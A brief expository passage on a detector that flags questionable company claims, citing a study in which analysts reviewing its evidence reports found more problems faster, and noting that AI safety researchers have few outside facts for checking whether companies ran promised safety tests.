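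The evidence for human review is encouraging but limited. Wen and Guo randomly assigned 14 regulatory analysts to work with or without the detector's reports, which showed the evidence for each flagged claim. Analysts with the reports had a detection rate 28 percentage points higher and worked 43% faster, with no significant increase in false alarms. Review also protects honest companies, since 41% of the false alarms in a sample of the detector's errors involved young companies whose ambitious claims appeared sincere.

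AI safety researchers have fewer outside facts to work with because outside audits are still rare. Patents and job advertisements can show whether a company is investing in AI, but they would reveal little about whether it ran a promised safety test.
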